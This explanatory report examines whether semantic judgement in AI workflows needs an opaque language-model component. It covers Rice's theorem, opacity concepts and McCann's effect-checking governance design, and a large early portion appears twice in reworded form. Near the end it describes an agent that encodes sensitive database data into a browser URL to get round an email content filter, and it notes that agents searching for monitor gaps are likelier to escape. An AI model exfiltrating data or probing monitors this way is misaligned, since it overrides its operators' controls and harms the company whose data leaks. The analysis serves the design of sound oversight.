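# Does semantic judgement in AI systems require an opaque component?

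## What are semantic judgement, opacity and transparent primitives?

Semantic judgement means deciding questions about meaning, truth or appropriateness, rather than about the form of a text or program. A system that answers customers' questions has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a system that acts for a company has to tell whether a policy fits a particular case. Designers often give such questions to a large language model, a neural network trained on large quantities of text, but nobody can yet explain in detail how such a network reaches its answers. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, Alan McCann (2026) argued that no more legible component could do the same work, based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of programs.

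The argument combines two bodies of work that developed separately. Computability theory is the mathematics of what programs can and cannot calculate. The literature on opacity belongs mostly to the philosophy of science and concerns what people do not know about the machines they use. Both use ordinary words in special senses, and much of the dispute depends on those senses.

### Judging an answer and checking a permission

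A program that checks answers to factual questions might receive a question and a reply, and output "correct" or "incorrect". If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the program could accept "Canberra" and reject "Sydney" by comparing each reply with a stored answer. But "the city that parliament moved to in 1927" is also correct, though it shares no words with the stored answer, and "Not Sydney, whatever people think" is true but doesn't answer the question. To classify these replies correctly, the program needs some information about what the words mean and about Australia.

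A permission check is a different kind of task. Mashin, the company where McCann works, makes software for running AI workflows. A program in that software can act on the world only by issuing requests, such as to fetch a web page or query a language model. A table lists the permission, if any, that each of the fourteen kinds of request requires, and the system compares that entry with the level of trust assigned to the program. Code at the lowest level, for instance, may not fetch web pages. The check always finishes, anyone can read the table, and what the web page is about does not affect the result. McCann contrasts this with questions such as whether an output is correct or whether the system should extend more trust to a program, which depend on how the output relates to the outside world.

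The permission check consists entirely of transparent primitives. A primitive is a basic operation from which programmers build larger programs, and it is transparent if its definition is known and can be inspected. Mashin's software has four primitives. "Code" does pure calculation, "memory" stores and retrieves data, "call" runs another program of the same kind, and "reason" sends a prompt to a language model and receives its text output. McCann regards only "reason" as opaque.

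A register machine has a set of counters and three instructions: add one to a counter; subtract one from a counter and jump to one of two places in the program, depending on whether the counter was already at zero; and halt. Given enough counters, it can calculate anything that any computer can. McCann gave a computer-checked proof that code, memory and call can together simulate a register machine. So the transparent primitives do not lack computing power in the ordinary sense, and if they fall short at semantic judgement, the reason must be something else.

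### Computable functions and the halting problem

A function is computable if some program calculates it. "Program" is usually defined precisely in terms of a Turing machine, which Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes as an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine does next and which state it enters, given its current state and the symbol under the head. Many other formalisms, including Python and the register machine, define exactly the same class of functions. This equivalence supports the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that the class includes every function a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues from current physics for a physical version of the thesis, that no physical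 device can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot, though it may compute functions faster.

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. A program may also run forever on some inputs, and the function it computes has no value for those inputs.

A yes/no question about a class of objects is decidable if some program outputs the right answer for every member of the class, and undecidable otherwise. Whether a number is prime is decidable. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing's argument from the 1930s starts by supposing that a program H always answers this question correctly. We could then use H to build a program D that takes a program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops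 forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it won't, and loops if H outputs that it will. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

The difficulty is only with programs that never halt, because no amount of waiting can show that a program will run forever. If a program does halt, running it will eventually show this, and the finished run is a witness, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check.

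In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions a program may be unable to compute. Theorists often let ordinary programs consult one as a built-in step to study what would follow if an undecidable question could be answered. For example, a program with an oracle for halting can solve the halting problem simply by consulting it. An oracle's specification states which answers it gives, but it has no mechanism for producing them. McCann's formal model treats the "reason" primitive as an oracle, although McCann states that language models are themselves computable because they are matrix multiplications over fixed numbers.

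### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on input-output behaviour, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Outputs n + 1 for every number n" is extensional, but "has fewer than a hundred lines" is not, since a long program and a short one can compute the same function. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial extensional property is undecidable, which means no program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

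The proof, which Bédard gives in full, turns any supposed decision procedure into a solution of the halting problem. Let P be a non-trivial extensional property, and suppose a program R decides it. Consider a program L that loops forever on every input, and assume that L lacks P. (If L has P, run the same argument on the property "not P".) Since P is non-trivial, some program K has it. Now take any program M and any input x, and suppose one wants to know whether M halts on x. Write a new program N that does the following on an input n:

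1. Run M on x, and discard the result.
2. If that run finishes, run K on n and output what K outputs.

If M halts on x, then N behaves exactly as K does, so N has P. If M never halts on x, then N never gets past the first step on any input and behaves exactly as L does, so N lacks P. Applying R to the text of N therefore reveals whether M halts on x. Since M and x were arbitrary, R would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

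In the running example, with a fixed list of a thousand factual questions with agreed answers, the property "gives the right answer to all thousand" is extensional. It is also non-trivial, since a lookup table containing the answers has it and a program that outputs "yes" to everything does not. By the theorem, no program can sort all possible question-answering programs into those that would answer every question correctly and those that would not.

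Whether a program answers all thousand questions correctly is undecidable because no general method can distinguish slow programs from those that will never finish. The difficulty of the facts has little to do with it. If a program stops on every question, we can check it by running it on all thousand and comparing the answers. The property "gives the right answer to all thousand within a million steps each" is decidable, but it is not extensional, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. An unlimited supply of questions is harder, because no finite round of testing can show that a program answers them all correctly, even if it always stops.

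### What the theorem covers and what it leaves open

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must work for a whole class of programs, and doesn't apply to any one program taken alone. As Bédard points out, every finite set is decidable, since a program can contain a list of the members. Similarly, the correct verdict on one given program is either "yes" or "no", and a program that prints that word is a decision procedure for that case. This doesn't help anyone find out which word to print, but people sometimes do so by proving that a given program meets its specification. Proof has limits too, because for any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is some program and input for which the program never halts and the theory contains no proof of it. A stronger theory may contain one.

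*The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the control of AI systems and gives two conditions that must hold: the programs can express any computation, and the property in question is a non-trivial one about their behaviour. A designer can restrict what the programs can express, which can make the property decidable, or leave them unrestricted and accept that no general test exists. Some traits of machines do not fit the theorem's conditions. Fox, arguing against an earlier proof that the control of intelligent machines is undecidable, concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether properties such as being moral or safely contained are decidable for an arbitrary machine.

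The program in the running example takes a question and a reply, and outputs a verdict on the reply. This differs from the task that Rice's theorem rules out, which is to take a program and give a verdict on everything it would ever do.

### Senses of opacity

The simplest reason people don't know how a system works is that its owner keeps it secret. A company may let customers query a model but keep the model's internal numbers on its own servers. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes this restricted access from opacity that comes from the complexity of the computation, which affects all users equally. Publishing the model would end the secrecy but would not make the computation less complex.

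The standard account of opacity from complexity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose subject was computer simulation in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time, as Humphreys defined it in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the person's nature, knowing them all is impossible. Most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings on this account, because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide the failure into two parts. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have access and still be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time available. Someone who knows the processor's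 circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world"; a climate model has far too many steps for that. (Durán and Formanek go on to argue that people can have good reason to trust such results anyway.)

Opacity in Humphreys's sense is a relation between a process and an observer, and it can change. Humphreys notes that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate. Which elements are relevant also depends on the observer. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) observes that the developers of a machine-learning system can typically look up the values of its learned parameters, but that for many people these values are the wrong thing to know.

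A component can also be opaque because it lacks meaningful parts. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three forms of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure and requires, for example, a proof that training will settle on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these distinctions to sort its models, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

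A system can have one of the three forms of transparency without the others. A decision tree with a million branches may be decomposable, since each branch has a plain description, but far too large for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton therefore denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear models are inherently transparent, because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable part may mislead. For example, a linear model that predicts flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also has information on old age and weak immunity. A hundred thousand explicit rules may therefore be no easier to understand than the language model they replace.

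In McCann's own sense, architectural opacity, the observer is a program rather than a person. A component is architecturally opaque if the system that calls it cannot work out its input-output behaviour by static analysis, that is, without running it. This has little to do with whether people can understand the component. For example, a ten-line program might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and print the first one it finds. A beginner could explain each line, but neither the beginner nor any program has a general method for predicting from the text whether such programs will ever print anything. Conversely, a network with a few thousand weights and only a hundred possible inputs may mean nothing to a human reader, but another program can tabulate its whole behaviour by working through the arithmetic for each input.

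### A network of known multiplications

Neural networks show why these senses need separating. A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −2, the sum is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −0.5. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero, so the unit outputs 0. A language model does billions of these calculations, mostly as matrix multiplications, and anyone who has the weights can print out every one of the calculations.

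Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since all its weights are open to inspection. But we lack an interpretation of the mathematics in terms of the thing the network is about. Suppose a language model labels the reply "Canberra" correct. A printout of the model's calculations would account for that verdict completely, but an untrained reader would not find Australia, a capital, or a reason in it. Duede explains this using levels distinguished by the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Nobody wrote the high-level procedure that the network follows, because it took shape during training, so nobody knows what the procedure is or how the weights carry it out.

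Philosophers' descriptions of training seem to conflict, but I don't think they really disagree. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats the training procedure as transparent and only the finished network as opaque; students in a first course write the procedure out themselves. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, hold that the learning is also opaque, even to designers with full access to it, because small differences in the starting weights or the training data can lead to very different results, and each adjustment affects the next.

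## What are semantic judgement, opacity and transparent primitives?

Semantic judgement is the task of deciding a question about meaning, truth or appropriateness, rather than about the form of a text or program. A system that answers customers' questions must tell right answers from wrong ones, and a system that acts for a company must tell whether a policy fits a particular case. Designers often give such questions to a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, but nobody can yet explain in detail how such a network reaches its answers. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, Alan McCann (2026) argued that nothing whose workings are easier to explain could do the same work. He based this on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of programs.

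The argument combines computability theory with the literature on opacity, two bodies of work that developed separately. Computability theory is the mathematics of what programs can and cannot calculate. The literature on opacity, mostly from the philosophy of science, is about what people don't know about the machines they use. Both give ordinary words special meanings, and much of the dispute depends on those meanings.

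### Judging an answer and checking a permission

Suppose a program judges whether replies to factual questions are correct. It receives a question and a reply, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the program could accept "Canberra" and reject "Sydney" by comparing each reply with a stored answer. But "the city that parliament moved to in 1927" is also correct, even though it doesn't contain the stored answer, and "Not Sydney, whatever people think" is true but doesn't answer the question. To judge these replies, the program needs some grasp of what the words mean and some knowledge of Australia.

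A permission check is a different kind of task. Mashin, the company where McCann works, makes software for running AI workflows. Programs in that software cannot act on the world directly and can only issue requests, such as to fetch a web page or query a language model. A table lists the permission, if any, that each of the fourteen kinds of request requires, and the system compares that entry with the program's level of trust. Untrusted code, for instance, may not fetch web pages. The check always finishes, anyone can read the table, and the web page's subject does not affect the result. McCann contrasts this with questions such as whether an output is correct or whether the system should extend more trust, which depend on how the output relates to the world.

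The permission check consists entirely of transparent primitives. These are basic operations with known, inspectable definitions, and programmers build larger programs from them. Mashin's software has four primitives. "Code" does pure calculation, "memory" stores and retrieves data, "call" runs another program of the same kind, and "reason" sends a prompt to a language model and receives its text output. McCann treats only "reason" as opaque.

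A register machine has a set of counters and three instructions: add one to a counter; subtract one from a counter, jumping to one of two places in the program depending on whether the counter was already at zero; and halt. Given enough counters, it can calculate anything that any computer can. McCann gave a computer-checked proof that code, memory and call can together simulate a register machine. The transparent primitives therefore do not lack computing power in the ordinary sense, and if they fall short at semantic judgement, there must be another reason.

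### Computable functions and the halting problem

A computable function is a function that some program calculates. The usual way to make "program" exact is the Turing machine, which Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes as an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine does next and which state it enters, given its current state and the symbol under the head. Many other formalisms, including Python and the register machine, yield exactly the same class of functions. This equivalence motivates the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that the class includes every function a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from current physics for a physical version of the thesis, on which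 no physical device can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot, though it may compute a function faster.

A program is text, so one program can take another as its input. A program may also run forever on some inputs, and the function it computes has no value for those inputs.

A yes/no question about a class of objects is decidable if some program gives the right answer for every member of the class; otherwise it is undecidable. For example, whether a number is prime is decidable. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that it is undecidable, and the proof is short. If a program H always answered the question correctly, we could use it to build a program D that takes a program's text as input. D would use H to find out whether that program halts when given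 its own text, then loop forever if the answer is yes and stop if it is no. When run on its own text, D would do the opposite of what H predicted. H would then be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. The finished run is a witness, a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check. But no amount of waiting can show that a program will never halt.

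In computability theory, an oracle is an assumed device that answers questions a program may be unable to compute. Theorists often let ordinary programs consult an oracle as a built-in step to study what would follow if an undecidable question could be answered. With an oracle for halting, the halting problem becomes trivial. An oracle is defined by the answers it gives and has no mechanism, so theorists need not suppose that it exists. McCann's formal model treats the "reason" primitive as an oracle, although McCann is explicit that language models are themselves computable because they are matrix multiplications over fixed numbers.

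### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on their input-output behaviour, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. For example, outputting n + 1 for every number n is an extensional property, but having fewer than a hundred lines is not, since a long program and a short one can compute the same function. An extensional property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial extensional property is undecidable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary program as input and always correctly output whether that program has the property.

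The proof, which Bédard gives in full, turns any supposed decision procedure into a solution of the halting problem. Let P be a non-trivial extensional property, and suppose a program R decides it. Consider a program L that loops forever on every input, and assume that L lacks P. (If L has P, run the same argument on the property "not P".) Since P is non-trivial, some program K has it. Now take any program M and any input x, and suppose one wants to know whether M halts on x. Write a new program N that does the following on an input n:

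1. Run M on x, and discard the result.
2. If that run finishes, run K on n and output what K outputs.

If M halts on x, N behaves exactly as K does, so N has P. If M never halts on x, N never gets past the first step on any input and behaves exactly as L does, so N lacks P. Applying R to the text of N therefore tells us whether M halts on x. Since M and x were arbitrary, R would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

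In the running example, suppose there is a fixed list of a thousand factual questions with agreed answers. The property "gives the right answer to all thousand" is extensional. It is also non-trivial, since a lookup table containing the answers has it and a program that outputs "yes" to everything does not. So no program can sort all possible question-answering programs into those that would get full marks and those that would not.

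This difficulty arises because some programs never stop, and has little to do with the facts being asked about. If a program stops on every question, one can put the thousand questions to it and check the answers. But if a program has produced nothing after an hour, no general method can determine whether it is slow or will never finish. The property "gives the right answer to all thousand within a million steps each" is decidable, but it is not extensional, because two programs can compute the same function while only one is fast enough to have the property. If the supply of questions is unlimited, no finite number of successful tests can establish that a program would answer them all correctly, even if it always stops.

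### What the theorem covers and what it leaves open

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must work for a whole class of programs, so it settles nothing about any one program. Bédard points out that every finite set is decidable, since a program can contain a list of the set's members. Similarly, the correct verdict on one given program is either "yes" or "no", and a program that prints that word is a decision procedure for a class of one. This does not help anyone find out which word to print, but people do find out in particular cases by proving that a program meets its specification. Such proofs have a different kind of limit. For any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a program that never halts on a particular input even though the theory contains no proof of this, though a stronger theory may contain one.

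According to *The Two Boundaries* (2026), which applies Rice's theorem to the control of AI systems, the theorem applies only when the programs can express any computation and the property is a non-trivial one about their behaviour. A designer can therefore either restrict what the programs can express, which can make the property decidable, or leave them unrestricted and accept that no general test exists. Not every trait of a machine fits the theorem's conditions. Fox disagrees with an earlier argument that the control of intelligent machines is undecidable. Rice's theorem, Fox concludes, does not settle such questions in general, so it may be possible to decide, for example, whether an arbitrary machine is moral or safely contained.

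The program in the running example takes a question and a reply, and outputs a verdict on the reply. Rice's theorem rules out a different task, in which the input is a program and the verdict must cover everything that program would ever do.

### Senses of opacity

The simplest reason people don't know how a system works is that its owner keeps it secret. For example, a company may let customers query a model but keep the model's internal numbers on its own servers. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes this restricted access from opacity that comes from the complexity of the computation, which affects all users equally. Publishing the numbers would end the secrecy without making the computation any less complex.

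The standard account of opacity from complexity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose subject was computer simulation in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time, as Humphreys defined it in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the person's nature, knowing them all is impossible. Most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings on this account, because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide the failure into two parts. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have access and still be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time available. Someone who knows the processor's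 circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world"; a large simulation has far too many steps for that. (Durán and Formanek go on to argue that people can have good reason to trust such results anyway.)

Opacity in Humphreys's sense is a relation between a process and an observer, and it can change. Humphreys notes that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate. Which elements are relevant also depends on the observer. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) observes that the developers of a machine-learning system can typically look up the values of its learned parameters, but that for many people these values are the wrong thing to know.

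A model can also be opaque because it lacks meaningful parts. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three forms of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A learning procedure has *algorithmic transparency* if, for example, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these distinctions, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

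A model can have one of these three forms of transparency and lack another. A decision tree with a million nodes may be decomposable, since each node has a plain description, but it is too large for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton therefore denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear models are intrinsically transparent, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable part may mislead. For example, when a linear model predicts flu risk, the weight it gives to vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information on old age and weak immunity. Replacing a language model with a hundred thousand explicit rules may therefore not make the system any easier to understand.

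In McCann's own sense, architectural opacity, the observer is a program instead of a person. A component is architecturally opaque if the system that calls it cannot determine its input-output behaviour by static analysis, that is, by examining it without running it. This has little to do with legibility to people. For example, a ten-line program might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and print the first one it finds. A beginner could explain each line, but no person or program has a general method for predicting from the text whether such programs will ever print anything. Conversely, a small neural network may mean nothing to a human reader even though another program can calculate from its weights exactly which inputs lead to which output.

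### A network of known multiplications

Neural networks show why these senses need separating. A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −2, the sum is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −0.5. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero, so the unit outputs 0. A language model performs billions of these multiplications, mostly as matrix operations, and anyone who has the weights can print out every one.

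A network is therefore fully transparent in a mathematical sense, as Duede grants in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), because all its weights can be inspected. But we lack an interpretation of the mathematics in terms of the network's subject matter. Suppose a language model labels the reply "Canberra" correct. The printout would account for that verdict completely, but a reader would find nothing in it recognizable as Australia, a capital or a reason. Duede explains this using levels of transparency that the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished. The network's high-level procedure took shape during training and nobody wrote it, so nobody knows what it is or how the weights carry it out.

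Philosophers seem to disagree about whether training is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the training procedure as transparent and only the finished network as opaque; students in a first course often write parts of the procedure themselves. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, hold that the learning is also opaque, even to designers with full access to it, because the outcome is sensitive to the starting weights and the training data and because each adjustment feeds back into the next. Both views can be right, because the rule for adjusting the weights fits on a page, but the result of applying it millions of times can still be opaque.

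### Three claims about necessity

In this report, a component of a system is opaque if the relevant observer, whether a person or a machine, cannot explain its outputs through steps that the observer can follow. The claim that semantic judgement requires an opaque component can therefore mean quite different things, depending on who or what the observer is.

The strong claim is that no system made only of transparent computable parts can do what the opaque component does. For the running example, this means that no program made of legible steps, however long, could judge replies as well as a language model. Proving this would require a proof about all possible programs, and a single working counterexample would refute it. The claim also depends heavily on what "transparent" means. If matrix multiplication counts as a transparent part, then a language model is itself made only of such parts,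 and the strong claim fails. A defender needs a stricter sense of the word, perhaps Lipton's decomposability.

The relative claim is that a system that relies on a judging component cannot fully analyse that component, so it must treat it as a black box. The observer here is the calling system, such as workflow software that passes replies to a judge. On this view, the software cannot work out from the judge's code every verdict the judge will give. That might be true even if the judge were a page of rules that anyone could read, so the relative claim alone is no reason to prefer a neural network.

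The practical claim is that no transparent system of usable size and cost matches an opaque one on tasks people care about. Computability theory has little or no bearing on this claim, since a function counts as computable however long the program and however slow the calculation. Testing the claim would require building a readable judge, measuring how often its verdicts on real replies are right, and comparing its accuracy and cost with those of a language model. The result may be different in a few years.

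## How does the argument from undecidability run?

McCann published the Necessity Theorem in April 2026 with a companion result, the Sufficiency Theorem, which holds that four primitives are enough to build any intelligent system that works in discrete steps. The primitives are code, memory, call and reason, where reason is the call to a language model. The Necessity Theorem holds that a designer cannot drop reason or rebuild it from computable parts. Mashin's *Research* page presents McCann's papers as the theoretical foundations of the company's approach.

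### A workflow with a language model inside

An example program in Mashin's documentation takes the subject and body of an email, uses a language model to assign a priority and a category, and returns both. Two further lines allow the program to use the model and forbid it to send email. According to Mashin's *Key Concepts*, if a program attempts something its permissions forbid, execution stops and the system records the denial. Anyone can follow that part of the process, but the decision about which emails are urgent happens inside the model.

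In *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), McCann describes a longer workflow that asks a model for a plan, stores the plan, passes it to an outside tool and returns the tool's response. Each of the three requests goes through the same wrapper, which first runs a series of yes/no checks, including one on the program's level of trust and one on its permissions. If every check succeeds, the wrapper carries out the request and records it. If one fails, the program in the formal model loops forever, so it returns no answer rather than a wrong one. McCann proves that no program can get an unauthorized request through the wrapper.

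The same paper contains a weaker result, also called "reason necessity". McCann sorts requests into non-overlapping classes, with model calls in one class and memory operations in another. Only reason issues requests in the first class, so a system without reason cannot issue a model call. This result follows from the sorting and leaves open whether ordinary code could work out the email's priority without calling a model, which is the question the Necessity Theorem addresses.

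### The proof

A replacement for reason would be a computable function f that takes any text and returns text. For every prompt, f would have to respond adequately to the task the prompt describes. McCann concentrates on one kind of task, answering factual questions, and defines a property C. A function has C if it correctly answers every prompt that asks a factual question about the world.

This definition covers the judge of replies from the running example, because "Is 'Canberra' a correct answer to 'What is the capital of Australia?'" is also a factual question. A function with property C would therefore also be a perfect judge of factual replies.

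McCann next argues that C meets the two conditions of Rice's theorem. It is extensional because it depends only on the answers that f gives. To show that C is non-trivial, McCann gives an example of a function that lacks it and one that has it. The first always returns "yes", and so gets "Is 2 + 2 = 5?" wrong. The second is a lookup table, which answers correctly for the finite set of questions it contains. However, McCann also holds that no computable function has C for all questions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that C is non-trivial. If both conditions hold, no program can always determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether that program answers factual questions correctly.

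The argument so far concerns checking programs, but the theorem is about replacing a component. To connect the two, McCann supposes that some computable function f could do everything reason does, and draws two consequences.

First, no algorithm could verify f, because f's correctness is a non-trivial extensional property. This does not yet rule out f, since a function may be correct even if nobody can confirm it.

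The second consequence is meant to rule out f. If f could perform every semantic task, it could judge other programs. Given a program's text, f could simulate the program on test inputs and judge the outputs, and McCann infers that f could then decide whether any given program has the property in question. Rice's theorem excludes any such decision procedure, so f cannot exist.

A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without the simulation. "Does this program ever stop when its input is 7?" has a right answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A computable function that answered every factual question correctly would answer every question of this form too, which would solve the halting problem. So no computable function has C, provided that factual questions about the world include questions about programs. This is probably the best version of the argument. It also shows that the difficulty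 comes from questions about the long-run behaviour of programs, not from questions about Australia.

McCann extends the argument to future systems. Suppose a designer adds a grammar parser, an encyclopaedia database and a theorem prover to the transparent primitives. Each addition is computable, and a finite combination of computable parts is also computable, so the same argument applies to the function the enlarged system computes. McCann concludes that the need for an opaque component is permanent, "a theorem of computability theory, not a technological limitation". The result also supports the last of McCann's four "Laws of Governed Intelligence", that the system cannot complete itself. McCann proved this result on paper, whereas the results behind the other three laws are machine-checked.

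### McCann's replies to objections

McCann agrees that Mashin's checks are syntactic. A permission check, for example, doesn't depend on what an email means. Some readers will therefore object that a theorem about meaning seems irrelevant to the system. McCann replies that the theorem concerns semantic questions, such as whether an output is correct or a policy is appropriate, which McCann holds to be undecidable.

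McCann also considers a critic who builds a system that can express any computation, checks every effect, and contains no language model. McCann grants that such a system is possible but argues that it does not refute the theorem. An email program of this kind could reliably refuse to send mail, but in McCann's view it could not correctly judge its own outputs, for example whether it was right to mark a message as urgent.

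Another objection is that designers can escape Rice's theorem by restricting the programming language. Mashin already restricts its layer for pure calculation, where code cannot reach the network or the disk. McCann answers that the theorem is not about that layer. The tasks involve the outside world, and no restriction on the language can make them decidable, "because the world is not a formal system".

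This reply no longer relies on undecidability. Rice's theorem is about formal objects, namely programs and the functions they compute. If the problem is that nobody can state formally what counts as a correct answer, it would remain even for a program with only a hundred possible inputs, where nothing is undecidable. That problem might still be a good reason to use a language model, but it would need a separate argument.

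McCann gives a more conventional answer in *The Two Boundaries*, arguing that even where a restricted language makes an agent's behaviour decidable, the calculation may be infeasible in practice. For an agent with N tools, M possible parameter values and K steps, McCann estimates around M^(N×K) cases. Five tools, ten values and four steps would give 10^20. This argument is about the amount of computation needed, and it supports the practical claim more than the strong one.

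The last objection is that C is not extensional, but McCann's reply seems right. Which answers are correct does depend on the world, and one would change if Australia moved its capital. As long as the facts are fixed, however, two programs that give identical answers are either both correct or both incorrect, and the definition requires only that.

### From an irreplaceable component to an unanalysable one

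After these replies, McCann qualifies the theorem's claim. Because language models are themselves computable, McCann denies that the theorem shows a need for hypercomputation, the power to calculate functions that no program can. On this view, a system needs only architectural opacity, meaning a component that the calling system cannot analyse in advance.

McCann argues that if a system could fully analyse its own reason component, it could decide non-trivial semantic properties. Rice's theorem makes that impossible, so the system has to treat some component as a black box. The formal model represents reason as an oracle because the proof requires a component whose behaviour does not follow from the system's other primitives. McCann thinks real language models fit this role because the system that calls them cannot predict their outputs from first principles.

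In the terms used earlier, McCann has moved from the strong claim to the relative one. The theorem as first stated is that no computable function can replace reason. But the language model that carries out reason is itself a computable function, so the theorem, read literally, rules out the model as well as every rule-based judge. No language model answers all factual questions correctly, and if the halting argument is sound, none ever will. Since this limit applies equally to both kinds of judge, it gives no grounds for preferring the opaque one.

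McCann does try to separate them. In this formulation, the theorem shows that AI-complete problems (those as hard as building general intelligence) are out of reach for any system built only from computable parts whose source code settles everything they do. But a language model is in much the same position, because its weights, its input and any random numbers together determine its output completely. The weights are enormous and nobody wrote them by hand, which matters a great deal for human understanding, but who wrote a program and how long it is make no difference in computability theory.

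The last step of the proof already included both the claim that no algorithm can verify f, which is close to the relative claim, and the claim that no such f exists, which is the strong one. The qualification removes the strong claim and leaves the claim about verification.

The relative claim rules out much less. It allows the same model to be a black box to the workflow software while a separate tool, working from the weights, explains its verdicts to an engineer. McCann writes that "the formal guarantee holds regardless of what fills the oracle role", so a better model can replace a worse one without any change to the architecture. In the formal model, McCann leaves the oracle's responses unconstrained and does not represent probabilities, so the proofs don't require the component to judge well and would hold even if it returned random text.

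### Checking effects without opening the judge

The theorem does not depend on the oracle's answers, which is useful because McCann wants to justify a design in which decidable rules check everything the system does, while the component that makes judgements stays closed. The design depends on a distinction that McCann draws in *The Two Boundaries* between effects and content. Effects are actions in the world, such as sending a message or writing to a database. Content is what a model's output means, including whether it is true or harmful.

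McCann illustrates the distinction with an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A content filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent retrieves sensitive data from the database, encodes it in a web address and opens that address in the browser. The filter works as its designers intended, but they never connected it to the browser, so the data leaves the company. If every network request had to pass through one checkpoint, the browser's requests would too.

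McCann applies Rice's theorem in a more usual way, treating a program as a function from inputs to pairs of an output and a record of the effects produced. "All its effects comply with the policy" is then an extensional property, and it is non-trivial if the policy permits some programs and forbids others. So no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will comply. A system can instead check the program's requests. Each request is structured data, and whether it has the required permission is decidable, even if the program that produced it can perform arbitrary computation.

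McCann prefers this to monitoring because the risk from small gaps grows with each action. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That comes to 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. The calculation assumes that actions are independent and spread evenly over the covered and uncovered ways of acting. An agent that repeats a few well-covered actions would be much less likely to escape the monitor, and one that searches for gaps would be more likely to.

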